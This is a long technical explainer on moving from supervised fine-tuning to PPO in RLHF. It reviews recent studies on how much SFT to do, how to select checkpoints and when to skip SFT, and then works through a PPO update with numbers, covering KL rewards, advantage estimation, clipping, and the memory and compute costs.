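There is little direct evidence on whether the PPO prompts should overlap with the SFT examples. If a prompt is in both sets and SFT repeats its example response several times, the model may nearly memorise that response. Its responses during PPO would then vary least on the shared prompts. A team can check for this by comparing the spread of reward scores on prompts from the SFT set with the spread on new prompts. Keeping the two sets separate avoids the problem, but they should still contain similar kinds of prompts, or SFT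 will not prepare the model for PPO.

Another team can't reproduce a small fine-tuning sample from its size alone. If two teams each draw 10,000 examples at random from the 123,169 filtered TL;DR posts of Stiennon and colleagues, they will have only about 812 in common. A seed fixes the sample only if the second team also uses the same sampling code on the same version of the dataset, with the same filtering and order. Publishing a list of example identifiers in training order is safer.

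In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much SFT datasets of the same size can differ. They made three sets of 2,000 examples for a vision-language model that can zoom into images and run code. The sets had about the same number of tokens and shared 500 examples without tools, but differed in the number of tool calls per example in the other 1,500. They then trained all three SFT models with identical reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

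| Tool calls in each tool-using example | Responses that use a tool, after SFT | Responses that use a tool, after RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

"2,000 examples, one epoch" describes the training on each of the three sets, but one resulting model uses tools fourteen times as often as another. The models have similar accuracies, so the benchmark average alone would not show this difference. The sets were designed to differ, and random samples from one source would probably differ less.

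Hu and colleagues also tried a new selection rule on the set with the most tool calls. They kept the examples with the most reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the set's tokens, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training about the same. After reinforcement learning, this model did better than the original on all five benchmarks. A team that uses a rule like this needs to publish the rule or the selected examples.

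### Does low perplexity predict a good start?

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, propose a simple test of whether an SFT model is ready for PPO, which is that its perplexity should be below 20. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T)·Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means an average loss of 3.0, which is the loss from guessing evenly among 20 tokens.

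The evidence comes from five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, each trained separately on three corpora: TinyStories (simple stories), CNN/DailyMail (news) and Wikitext-103 (encyclopaedia articles). Each of the fifteen configurations had five epochs of SFT on 10,000 examples, then 250 PPO steps of 32 rollouts each, after the team fixed software and precision faults that had stopped training. The reward models were trained without human preferences. A program made the worse response in each training pair by cutting good text short, shuffling its sentences or swapping in text from another example.

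The table gives the SFT perplexity, then the change in average score during PPO. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4; −0.075 | 70.3; −0.187 | 115.1; −0.062 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5; +0.238 | 29.4; −0.198 | 53.5; +0.044 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5; +1.355* | 16.2; −0.259 | 25.4; −1.043* |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0; +0.226 | 18.8; −0.194 | 24.4; +0.015 |
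| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3; +0.724* | 12.7; −0.001 | 16.7; +0.272* |

The score rose significantly in three configurations and fell significantly in one. In the other eleven, PPO made no clear difference.

A perplexity below 20 was not enough to ensure a significant gain from PPO. Of the eight configurations below 20, only three gained significantly, and three others scored slightly lower after PPO, including SmolLM2-360M on news, which had a perplexity of 12.7. None of the seven configurations above 20 gained significantly. This fits the rule, but if perplexity had no effect, all three gains would still fall among the eight low-perplexity configurations 12% of the time.

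Haque and colleagues also note that every rise of more than 0.2 came from a perplexity below 20. But each configuration had its own reward model, so 0.2 is a larger improvement on some scales than on others. Four of those five rises were on TinyStories, while all five changes on the news corpus were negative. Because TinyStories is easy to predict, it gives low perplexities, and the corpus therefore explains the results about as well as perplexity does.

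Their full hypothesis also requires the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones. A reward model that doesn't could explain the failures on news, but they set no threshold for how well it must separate them. Without a threshold, any failure below 20 can be attributed to the reward model, which makes the hypothesis hard to disprove.

Whether a model meets the perplexity cut-off also depends on its tokenizer. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 300. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the perplexity is 20.1 and the model fails the test. If the other splits it into 120, the perplexity is 12.2 and the model passes. The Pythia and SmolLM2 models use different tokenizers. The paper is also unclear about which text to measure, since it describes its perplexities as coming from generated continuations in one place and from reference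 text in another. The choice matters because a model that repeats itself can have a very low perplexity on its own output.

Each configuration had one run, and the significance tests cover only differences between 200 prompts, so they can show that a particular trained policy scores higher than its SFT model, but not that PPO would do the same with another seed. The gain for SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103 is the weakest of the three, with a p-value of about 0.02, and would not be significant after correcting for fifteen tests. The scores come from the reward model that PPO was maximising, so higher scores do not necessarily mean better text. Some of the eleven flat results might have changed with longer training, since 250 steps give only 8,000 rollouts, compared with 2 million in the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

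Every model received the same amount of SFT, which is the main limitation in using these results to decide how much to do. The results compare models and corpora, so they do not show that a team with a perplexity of 25 should keep training until it reaches 19. A perplexity far above 20 is a reason to look closely at the responses before running PPO, but 20 is not a useful target.

### When a better SFT score gives a worse start

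Kang and colleagues varied the amount of SFT in experiments that took more than a million GPU hours. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, 12-billion-parameter Mistral and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on maths solutions, changing the number of examples, the number of epochs and which examples they used. They then ran GRPO, which has no value model, with a reward for correct answers.

Repeating the data improved the SFT score for longer than it improved the score after reinforcement learning. Mistral's SFT score rose for up to four epochs, while its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Qwen's score after reinforcement learning fell with more SFT epochs, even though its SFT score was far above the untouched model's. In one set of Llama runs, SFT on varied examples without repeats scored 5% lower than SFT on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement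 learning.

Stopping after one epoch is not always best. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave a better final model than one epoch on all of them, although repeating the examples many times did harm.

The team then looked for something that a developer could measure after SFT to predict the final result. The usual measure is Pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, the estimate is

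Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its Pass@1 and Pass@64 are both 50%. Another solves every problem one time in ten, so its Pass@1 is only 10%, but its Pass@64 is 99.9%. The second model has more to gain from reinforcement learning, because it samples a correct answer to every problem sooner or later.

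The next table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the score after reinforcement learning.

| Measure after SFT | Llama, varying examples and epochs | Mistral, varying examples and epochs | Llama, varying selection | Mistral, varying selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out SFT examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

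Pass@1 is somewhat useful for ranking the candidates, but the other measures are better. Held-out loss works only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, which is why two cells are empty. It is the logarithm of held-out perplexity, so comparing perplexities in the same way is easier to defend than using a fixed cut-off. For a given model and dataset, rising held-out perplexity is a sign of too much SFT.

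Each column covers only 10 to 17 SFT models. Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT model and reported the best result, so the ranking is probably less reliable for a team with the budget for only one run. The comparison also excludes Qwen, because most of its final scores were close together regardless of the SFT.

Pass@k is less useful for comparing different task set-ups. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained models to solve puzzles one move at a time. In one version the model saw the starting board and a list of its moves so far, and in another it saw the current board. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a Pass@128 after SFT of 37% with the move list and 14% with the current board. After reinforcement learning, its average success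 rate was 1.0% with the move list and 89.7% with the current board. The model could find some solutions by luck in both versions, but it learned from them much more easily when it saw the current board.

Yuan and Xie also tested what happens with too little SFT. They saved checkpoints of the same Qwen model at 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of its SFT on Sudoku, and started a separate GRPO run from each. The reward was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. From the 21% checkpoint, the reward stayed at zero in every version of the task. From the 43% checkpoint, it rose when the model could see the current board, but not when it saw only the starting board and the moves. Even from the 100% checkpoint, the moves-only version did not reach the reward that the current-board version reached from 43%.

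The Sudoku experiment shows that the minimum amount of SFT depends on how the team presents the task, so a percentage of someone else's SFT run is not a useful setting to copy. The experiment gives no evidence that too much SFT does harm.

Whether it is better to start RL early can also depend on the test. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to click on the right part of a screen. They ran SFT on three kinds of examples: ordinary ones, ones generated by a slowly updated copy of the model, and ones generated by a larger model. For each kind, they started GRPO from the SFT checkpoints at steps 100 and 900. In the table, "familiar" means new screenshots from the simulated desktop used in training, and "unfamiliar" is the average of three benchmarks of real screenshots.

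| SFT examples | Familiar, from step 100 | Familiar, from step 900 | Unfamiliar, from step 100 | Unfamiliar, from step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 80.8% | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| From the model's own copy | 75.4% | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| From a larger model | 76.5% | 79.7% | 66.3% | 64.4% |

The early start gained 1.2 to 2.0 points on unfamiliar screens and lost 3.2 to 3.6 on familiar ones. A team that tested only on data like its training set would conclude that longer SFT was better.

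The gains on unfamiliar screens are small, and Li Chen and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its score on those same benchmarks. They repeated only one of the six configurations, the early start with examples from the larger model. Its scores varied across three seeds by 0.6 points on one unfamiliar benchmark and 0.4 on another. This makes noise a less likely explanation for the gains, but they did not repeat any late start. In their logs, the late start with the larger model's examples had less randomness in its tokens and more prompts on which every response got the same reward. Lost variety would explain the result, though they say they have not ruled out other causes.

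Stopping early is not the only way to preserve variety. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, change the SFT loss so that each token counts in proportion to its probability under the original model:

L = − Σₜ π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π₀ is the model before SFT and π is the model in training. A token that the original model gave a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one it gave 0.01, so SFT does less to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Using π₀ for the weights, instead of the changing π, raised Pass@16 by 14.76 points on a maths model. Starting reinforcement learning from models trained this way improved the final result by up to 9.57 points over other SFT methods. In a warm start, this loss would be slow to teach new formatting tags, because they are also unlikely under the original model.

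### How far this carries over to learned reward models

Apart from the work of Haque and colleagues, all of these reinforcement learning results come from rewards that a program can check.

The result with too little SFT probably applies least to PPO against a reward model. A puzzle checker gives every failed attempt a zero, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A reward model gives different scores to a poor response and a slightly less poor one, so PPO can improve a weaker starting model, unless its responses are so malformed that the scores are unreliable.

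The harm from too much SFT is more likely to carry over to PPO. Any reward model will give near-identical responses near-identical scores, so PPO, like GRPO, would have little to learn from. The harm might even be larger in this recipe, because PPO usually includes a KL penalty with the SFT model as the reference, which would hold the policy close to its narrow range of responses. Kang and colleagues and Li Chen and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

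Variety also carries a risk with a learned reward model that it does not carry with a correct checker. A correct maths checker judges strange solutions as accurately as ordinary ones, but a reward model can mistakenly give a strange response a high score, and an SFT model that writes more strange responses gives PPO more chances to find such mistakes. The best point to stop SFT before PPO may therefore be somewhat later than these experiments suggest. This is a guess, and testing it would require running PPO from several checkpoints of one SFT run, with the same reward model and several seeds per checkpoint.

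### Starting without SFT

The strongest evidence for skipping SFT is that its benefit shrinks as the starting model improves. Yu, He and colleagues trained four vision-language models with GRPO and DAPO, with and without SFT first. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards prompts on which the responses are all right or all wrong. The reward was mostly for correct answers, with a small part for the right format. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

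| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | SFT then GRPO | DAPO alone | SFT then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

Running SFT before reinforcement learning improved the weakest model by 3.3 points with GRPO and 7.0 with DAPO. It improved the strongest model by 1.0 point with GRPO and made no difference with DAPO. A strong model already produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, so reinforcement learning can start right away. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because the SFT examples contained full solutions from larger models, which the runs without SFT didn't use.

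Skipping SFT can work better than a badly chosen SFT stage. Kang and colleagues found that several kinds of SFT left Qwen worse after reinforcement learning than starting reinforcement learning from the base model. But Qwen's best final result came after SFT on a mixture of the longest and shortest solutions, so the problem was the examples more than SFT itself. The 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues reports similar disagreements in the literature. It also cites work finding that some methods appeared to beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, the two-stage recipe did best.

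With a learned reward model, skipping SFT makes sense when the available model already follows instructions, stops properly and gives varied answers. Usually this is because someone else has already done the SFT, as when Malik and colleagues began their PPO runs from the published Tülu 3 8B SFT model. Skipping SFT is much harder to justify for a model straight from pre-training. Ziegler and colleagues managed to do so for summarisation, but a pre-trained model asked a question may continue with more questions, and PPO would have to learn the whole format from scores alone.

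### Choosing a checkpoint

A practical approach is to save checkpoints throughout SFT, for instance every half epoch, and sample ten responses to each of a few hundred PPO prompts from every one. Four measurements then help to narrow them down:

- the share of responses that end before the length limit and have the right format
- the loss on held-out SFT examples
- the spread of reward-model scores within each prompt
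- the quality of the best of the ten responses, according to people or an AI judge other than the reward model

The last is a substitute for Pass@k when no program can check the answers. The reward model should not choose the best response here, because the highest of ten scores is more likely than the others to be wrong. Nobody has shown that this substitute predicts PPO results as well as Pass@64 predicted the maths results.

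The format measurement rules out checkpoints that are too early. Held-out loss and spread help rule out those that are too late, particularly once the loss starts to rise or most prompts get nearly identical responses. If two or three checkpoints remain, a short PPO run from each is a better way to choose than the SFT benchmark score. The comparison should include prompts unlike the SFT examples, since the clicking experiment had opposite results on familiar and unfamiliar screens.

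Stopping SFT after one epoch can produce quite different models depending on how long the run was planned to be, because the learning rate usually falls on a schedule set in advance. Haque and colleagues used batches of 32, so five epochs on 10,000 examples came to about 1,560 updates. The learning rate rose for the first 6% of updates, then fell along a cosine curve towards zero. After one epoch, it would still be at about 95% of its peak, whereas in a run planned for one epoch it would be near zero. Reproducing an early checkpoint therefore requires knowing the planned length of the run as well as the step at which it stopped.

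## The PPO update step by step, with numbers

PPO starts from the chosen SFT checkpoint. In each iteration, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The software scores them, estimates which tokens did better or worse than expected, and makes several gradient updates from the same responses before discarding them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to make this reuse safe. Simpler policy-gradient methods make one update per sample, and repeating the update on the same samples often causes destructively large changes to the policy.

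### One iteration in pseudocode

Here x is a prompt, y is a response of T tokens, K is the number of passes over the batch, and c is the weight on the value loss.

```
for each batch of prompts x:

    # 1. Sample and record (no gradients)
    y        = sample(policy, x)
    score    = reward_model(x, y)          # one number per response
    logp_old = log_prob(policy, x, y)      # one number per token
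    logp_ref = log_prob(reference, x, y)
    V_old    = value_model(x, y)

    # 2. Build per-token rewards
    r    = -beta * (logp_old - logp_ref)
    r[T] = r[T] + score

    # 3. Compute advantages, last token first
    A_next = 0;  V_next = 0
    for t = T down to 1:
        delta  = r[t] + gamma * V_next - V_old[t]
        A[t]   = delta + gamma * lambda * A_next
        A_next = A[t];  V_next = V_old[t]
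    target = A + V_old

    # 4. Learn from the same responses K times
    repeat K times:
        for each minibatch, in random order:
            ratio       = exp(log_prob(policy, x, y) - logp_old)
            policy_loss = -min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A)
            value_loss  = 0.5 * (value_model(x, y) - target)^2
            loss        = mean over response tokens of
                          (policy_loss + c * value_loss)
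            update the policy and value model to reduce loss
```

The fourth block recomputes only the policy's log-probabilities and the value predictions, and everything else stays fixed until the next batch. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert warns that the hardest bugs in this loop are silent. If the code puts the score on the wrong token or includes the prompt in the loss, training still runs, but the policy learns the wrong thing. A small example with known answers helps catch such bugs, and the one below can be used to test any implementation.

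### From one score to three rewards

Suppose the policy generates a three-token response that ends with the end token, and the reward model scores it 1.2. The penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the discount γ is 1, and λ, which controls the advantage estimate, is 0.95. The next table lists every number the first three blocks produce.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
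| Probability under the reference model | 0.452 | 0.327 | 0.774 |
| Log-probability gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Reward | −0.005 | −0.010 | 1.205 |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| One-step error δ | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.205 |
| Advantage | 0.366 | 0.285 | 0.205 |
| Value target | 1.166 | 1.185 | 1.205 |

The gap at token t compares the policy that sampled the response, π_old, with the reference model ρ:

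kₜ = log π_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log ρ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The reward is −β·kₜ at every token, plus the score at the last one:

rₜ = −β·kₜ for t < T, and r_T = score − β·k_T

The first two tokens are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, so each gets a small penalty. The third is less likely, so it gets a bonus of 0.005. The gap can be negative for a single token or a whole response, even though the KL divergence, which is the average over all responses, can't be negative. The three gaps add up to 0.2, the log-ratio for the whole response. The three rewards add up to 1.2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.19, which matches the penalised objective.

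The minus sign is easy to leave out. In a 2023 blog post about OpenAI's original code, Huang and colleagues print an example that adds β times the gap instead of subtracting it. Code copied from that example would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. In the three-token response, the rewards would be 0.005, 0.010 and 1.195, so close to the correct values that nobody would notice the error from the average reward.

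### Advantages and the value loss

The value Vₜ is the value model's prediction of the total reward still to come, made just before token t. V₁ therefore depends on the prompt alone. Once token 1 is known, the value model makes a new prediction, V₂, and the one-step error measures how much the outlook has changed:

δₜ = rₜ + γ·Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

For token 1, δ₁ = −0.005 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.095. Nothing follows the last token, so V₄ is 0 and δ₃ = 1.205 − 1.0 = 0.205. If the code reads V₄ from a padding token instead of setting it to 0, δ₃ is wrong and the mistake spreads backwards to every earlier token.

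Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + … = δₜ + γλ·Aₜ₊₁

The second form is the quicker one to compute, working backwards:

- A₃ = 0.205
- A₂ = 0.090 + 0.95 × 0.205 = 0.285
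- A₁ = 0.095 + 0.95 × 0.285 = 0.366

All three advantages are positive, so the PPO update pushes toward making all three tokens more likely. This depends on the value model's prediction as well as the score. If the value model had predicted 1.5 for this prompt, a score of 1.2 would have been below the prediction.

The setting λ determines how far the estimate relies on the value model.

| λ | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
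|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.205 |
| 0.95 | 0.366 | 0.285 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.295 | 0.205 |

At λ = 1, the later values cancel and A₁ is the actual total, 1.19, minus V₁. This estimate is right on average however poor the value model is, but it is noisy because it depends on which later tokens happened to be sampled. At λ = 0, A₁ depends on the next prediction, V₂, and not on the final score. If V₂ were too high by 0.5, A₁ would be too high by 0.5 at λ = 0, by 0.025 at λ = 0.95 and not at all at λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.95 therefore removes most of the error from a wrong prediction one token ahead, and the estimate is still less noisy than at λ = 1.

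A discount γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert explains that nearly all RLHF code sets γ to 1 because the score is for the whole response, so there is no good reason to give early tokens less of it. Even γ = 0.99 would shrink the final score to 0.7% of its value at the first token of a 500-token response.

The value model then learns from the same estimates. Its target is Aₜ + Vₜ, using the values recorded at sampling, and its loss is the squared error:

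L_value = ½·(V_new,t − targetₜ)²

Before the first update, the error at each token equals the advantage, so the three losses are 0.067, 0.041 and 0.021. The target for token 1 is 1.166, a little below the actual total of 1.19, because at λ = 0.95 it includes some of the value model's predictions.

Many implementations also clip the value loss. They compute a second loss with the new prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the old one, and use the larger of the two losses. Suppose an update moves V₁ from 0.8 to 1.05. The ordinary loss is 0.007, but the loss with the prediction clipped to 1.0 is 0.014, so the code uses 0.014. This loss stays constant while the prediction is clipped, so the value model gets no more gradient from that token in this batch unless its prediction moves back into the range.

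### The ratio and the clipped policy loss

In the first update on a batch, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses. After that it isn't, and the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

wₜ = π_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token that has become 10% more likely since sampling counts 10% more. The gradient of wₜ·Aₜ is

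∇(wₜ·Aₜ) = wₜ·Aₜ·∇log π_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so at a ratio of 1 it is an ordinary policy gradient, with the advantage as the weight. This also provides a simple check. Before the first update, every ratio should be 1 apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, partly because it would make these ratios differ from 1.

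Without a limit, PPO could keep raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage for as long as the passes lasted. The clipped loss removes the incentive to go past a range set by ε:

L_policy = −min( wₜ·Aₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ )

Here clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) leaves w alone inside the range and otherwise returns the nearer end.

Suppose that after a few updates the policy gives token 2 a probability of 0.52, up from 0.40. Its ratio is 1.3. With ε = 0.2, the two terms are

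- unclipped: 1.3 × 0.285 = 0.370
- clipped: 1.2 × 0.285 = 0.342

The smaller value is 0.342, so the loss is −0.342. It would be the same if the ratio were 1.31 or 1.29. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't affect the loss, and token 2 contributes zero gradient. Tokens 1 and 3 still contribute if their ratios remain inside the range.

The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If token 2's advantage were −0.285 and its ratio 1.3, the terms would be −0.370 and −0.342. PPO would take the unclipped −0.370, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping alone, without the minimum, would have left the mistake in place. Lambert sets out all the combinations, which reduce to this table for ε = 0.2:

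| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability |

Training logs usually include a "clip fraction", but the term has two meanings. Lambert's textbook defines it as the share of samples with ratios outside the clipping range, but its code counts only samples in the two cases where the gradient is zero. Teams comparing logs need to know which one their software reports.

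### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

The update uses the ratio wₜ to compare the policy with its version at the start of the batch, and the gap kₜ to compare it with the reference model. Their values are quite different for token 2.

| | Compared with the sampling policy | Compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at sampling | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Ratio after the updates | 1.30 | 1.59 |
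| Where PPO uses it | Policy loss, at every update | Rewards, once per batch |
| When the comparison model changes | Every batch | Never |

During the passes, token 2's reward stays at −0.010 even though the policy has moved further from the reference model. If the same token appeared in the same position in a later batch, still with probability 0.52, the penalty would be 0.05 × log 1.59, or 0.023.

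Using the wrong model's log-probabilities in either comparison breaks training. If the clipped loss used the reference model's log-probabilities, token 2's ratio would start at 1.22, already above the clipping limit, and PPO could never make that token more likely. If the rewards used the sampling policy's log-probabilities instead of the reference model's, every gap would be zero when the code computed the rewards. The penalty would vanish, and the policy could drift as far from the reference model as increased the reward model's score.

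The terminology makes this mistake more likely. Lambert sometimes calls the sampling policy the "reference" policy, and notes that it is not the one used for the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues' blog post says that β is adjusted automatically according to the KL between the current and previous policies, but Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it to reach a chosen KL from the starting model. The 2017 PPO paper also tests a KL penalty with a coefficient called β, but that penalty is for moving away from the sampling policy. The paper's fixed values, from 0.3 to 10, therefore have no bearing on a β of 0.05 here.

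### What clipping does and does not guarantee

The clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, and a token whose ratio is already past the limit in the favoured direction adds nothing to the gradient. Ratios can still leave the clipping range. For example, token 2 could have reached 1.3 if its ratio was 1.15 before an update large enough to overshoot the limit, and clipping would not have brought it back.

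A ratio outside the range can also keep growing. All tokens share the same weights, so an update that makes another token more likely may do the same for token 2. Adam, the usual optimiser, also carries over momentum from earlier gradients. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a small step will push a clipped sample's ratio further out whenever the whole batch's gradient points that way. In the paper's simulated control tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, and ratios above 4 appeared in almost every task even though ε was 0.2.

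Language models show a milder version of this. When Huang and colleagues replayed the start of an OpenAI run with PyTorch's Adam, the ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81. With the original TensorFlow version of Adam, which handles one small constant differently, they ranged from 0.74 to 1.23. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) treats a range of 0.5 to 2 as tight enough to limit the overall change in a policy. The PyTorch run's lowest ratio fell below that range.

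The policy as a whole may have changed a lot even if every sampled ratio is inside the range, because PPO only checks the tokens it sampled. Suppose token 2 had a probability of 0.40 and its two alternatives had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. If the alternatives' probabilities became 0.599999 and 0.000001, token 2 would still have a ratio of exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one would be about 2.9 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that this divergence has no upper limit, but that is a worst case, and the proof doesn't imply that ordinary training would come close to it.

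A more common problem is that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a token's probability has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond the limit, although its probability has changed by only about 0.01. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, although its probability has changed by 0.19. *BandPO* (2026) adds that the upper limit has no effect on very likely tokens. With ε = 0.2, this applies to any token that starts above 0.83, because multiplying its probability by 1.2 would take it past 1.

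The upper limit slows learning considerably for rare tokens. If the policy sampled a token in every batch and each batch raised its probability by 20%, the probability would take 26 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.1. This is another reason to use SFT to make good responses reasonably common before PPO starts. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability had moved, and got faster and more stable training than GRPO on maths problems. Those runs had no value model or learned reward model, so the gain may not carry over to this recipe.

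Clipping also doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over many batches. The ratio starts again at 1 with each batch, so a token whose probability rises 20% per batch is 6.2 times as likely after ten batches. Only the KL penalty in the rewards restrains the policy over a whole run.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because of one task. These policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned language model starts out competent and is kept close to a reference model. Lambert argues that PPO's own step limit therefore matters much less for language models.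 Many teams also make only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never happens. If the batch is split into more than one minibatch, clipping can happen even in the first pass.

### Why a score at the end makes the value model matter

The reward model scores a response only once, at the end. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists this sparse reward among the reasons why PPO on language models is so sensitive to its settings. Apart from the small KL terms, PPO has only the value model to help it divide credit for the score among several hundred tokens.

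The GAE weights show how strong this dependence is. The error at the last token, where the score arrives, has a weight of 0.95ˡ in the advantage of a token l places earlier.

| Distance from the last token | Weight at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 52 (first token of a 53-token summary) | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.00004 |

Suppose a 500-token response scores 1.2 and the value model predicts 1.0 at every token. Without the KL terms, the last token has an advantage of 0.2, the token 20 places earlier has 0.07, and the first few hundred have almost none. PPO would therefore reinforce the closing sentence, regardless of what made the response good.

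A well-trained value model changes its prediction when the response gets better or worse. If an invented fact at token 120 makes the prediction drop from 1.0 to 0.4, that token's one-step error is −0.6. This error lowers the advantage of token 120 by 0.6 and that of token 100 by 0.22, but doesn't affect the advantages of later tokens. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value model as acting like a reward model for every token.

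The value model learns its predictions from final scores. These predictions start out poor because most teams initialize the value model with the reward model's weights, and the reward model's outputs before the end token are meaningless. With long responses, PPO's early updates to the opening tokens depend almost entirely on these untrained predictions. Raising λ to 1 would remove the bias but bring back the noise. Qi and colleagues call value-model training expensive and often noisy, and many teams now avoid it by giving every token in a response the same advantage.

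### What the four networks cost

Lambert puts the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 GB in a 16-bit format, or 56 GB for four such networks. Training takes much more memory, because a common set-up stores a further 14 bytes for every weight it trains: 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. This adds 98 GB for each 7-billion-parameter network trained.

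The table also compares computation for four passes over each batch. The unit is one forward pass, or one run of the network over the text. A training pass counts as three units because the backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward step.

| Network | Weights | Gradients and optimiser | Work without training | Work in training | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 14 GB | 98 GB | 2 (sampling, log-probabilities) | 12 | 14 |
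| Value model | 14 GB | 98 GB | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Reference model | 14 GB | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Reward model | 14 GB | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| All four | 56 GB | 196 GB | 5 | 24 | 29 |

The total of 252 GB exceeds the capacity of three 80 GB GPUs, even before counting the intermediate results that training must also store. SFT on the same text would take 3 units of work per pass instead of 29. The value model accounts for nearly half of both the memory and the arithmetic, while the two frozen networks together add 7% to 8% of the arithmetic and 11% of the memory.

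The table understates how long sampling takes. The policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU must read all 14 GB of weights for each token. At 3 terabytes per second, each read takes about 4.7 milliseconds, so a 500-token response needs at least 2.3 seconds. The other networks can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Large sampling batches are efficient because the GPU can use each read for many responses, but the batch may have to wait for its longest response.

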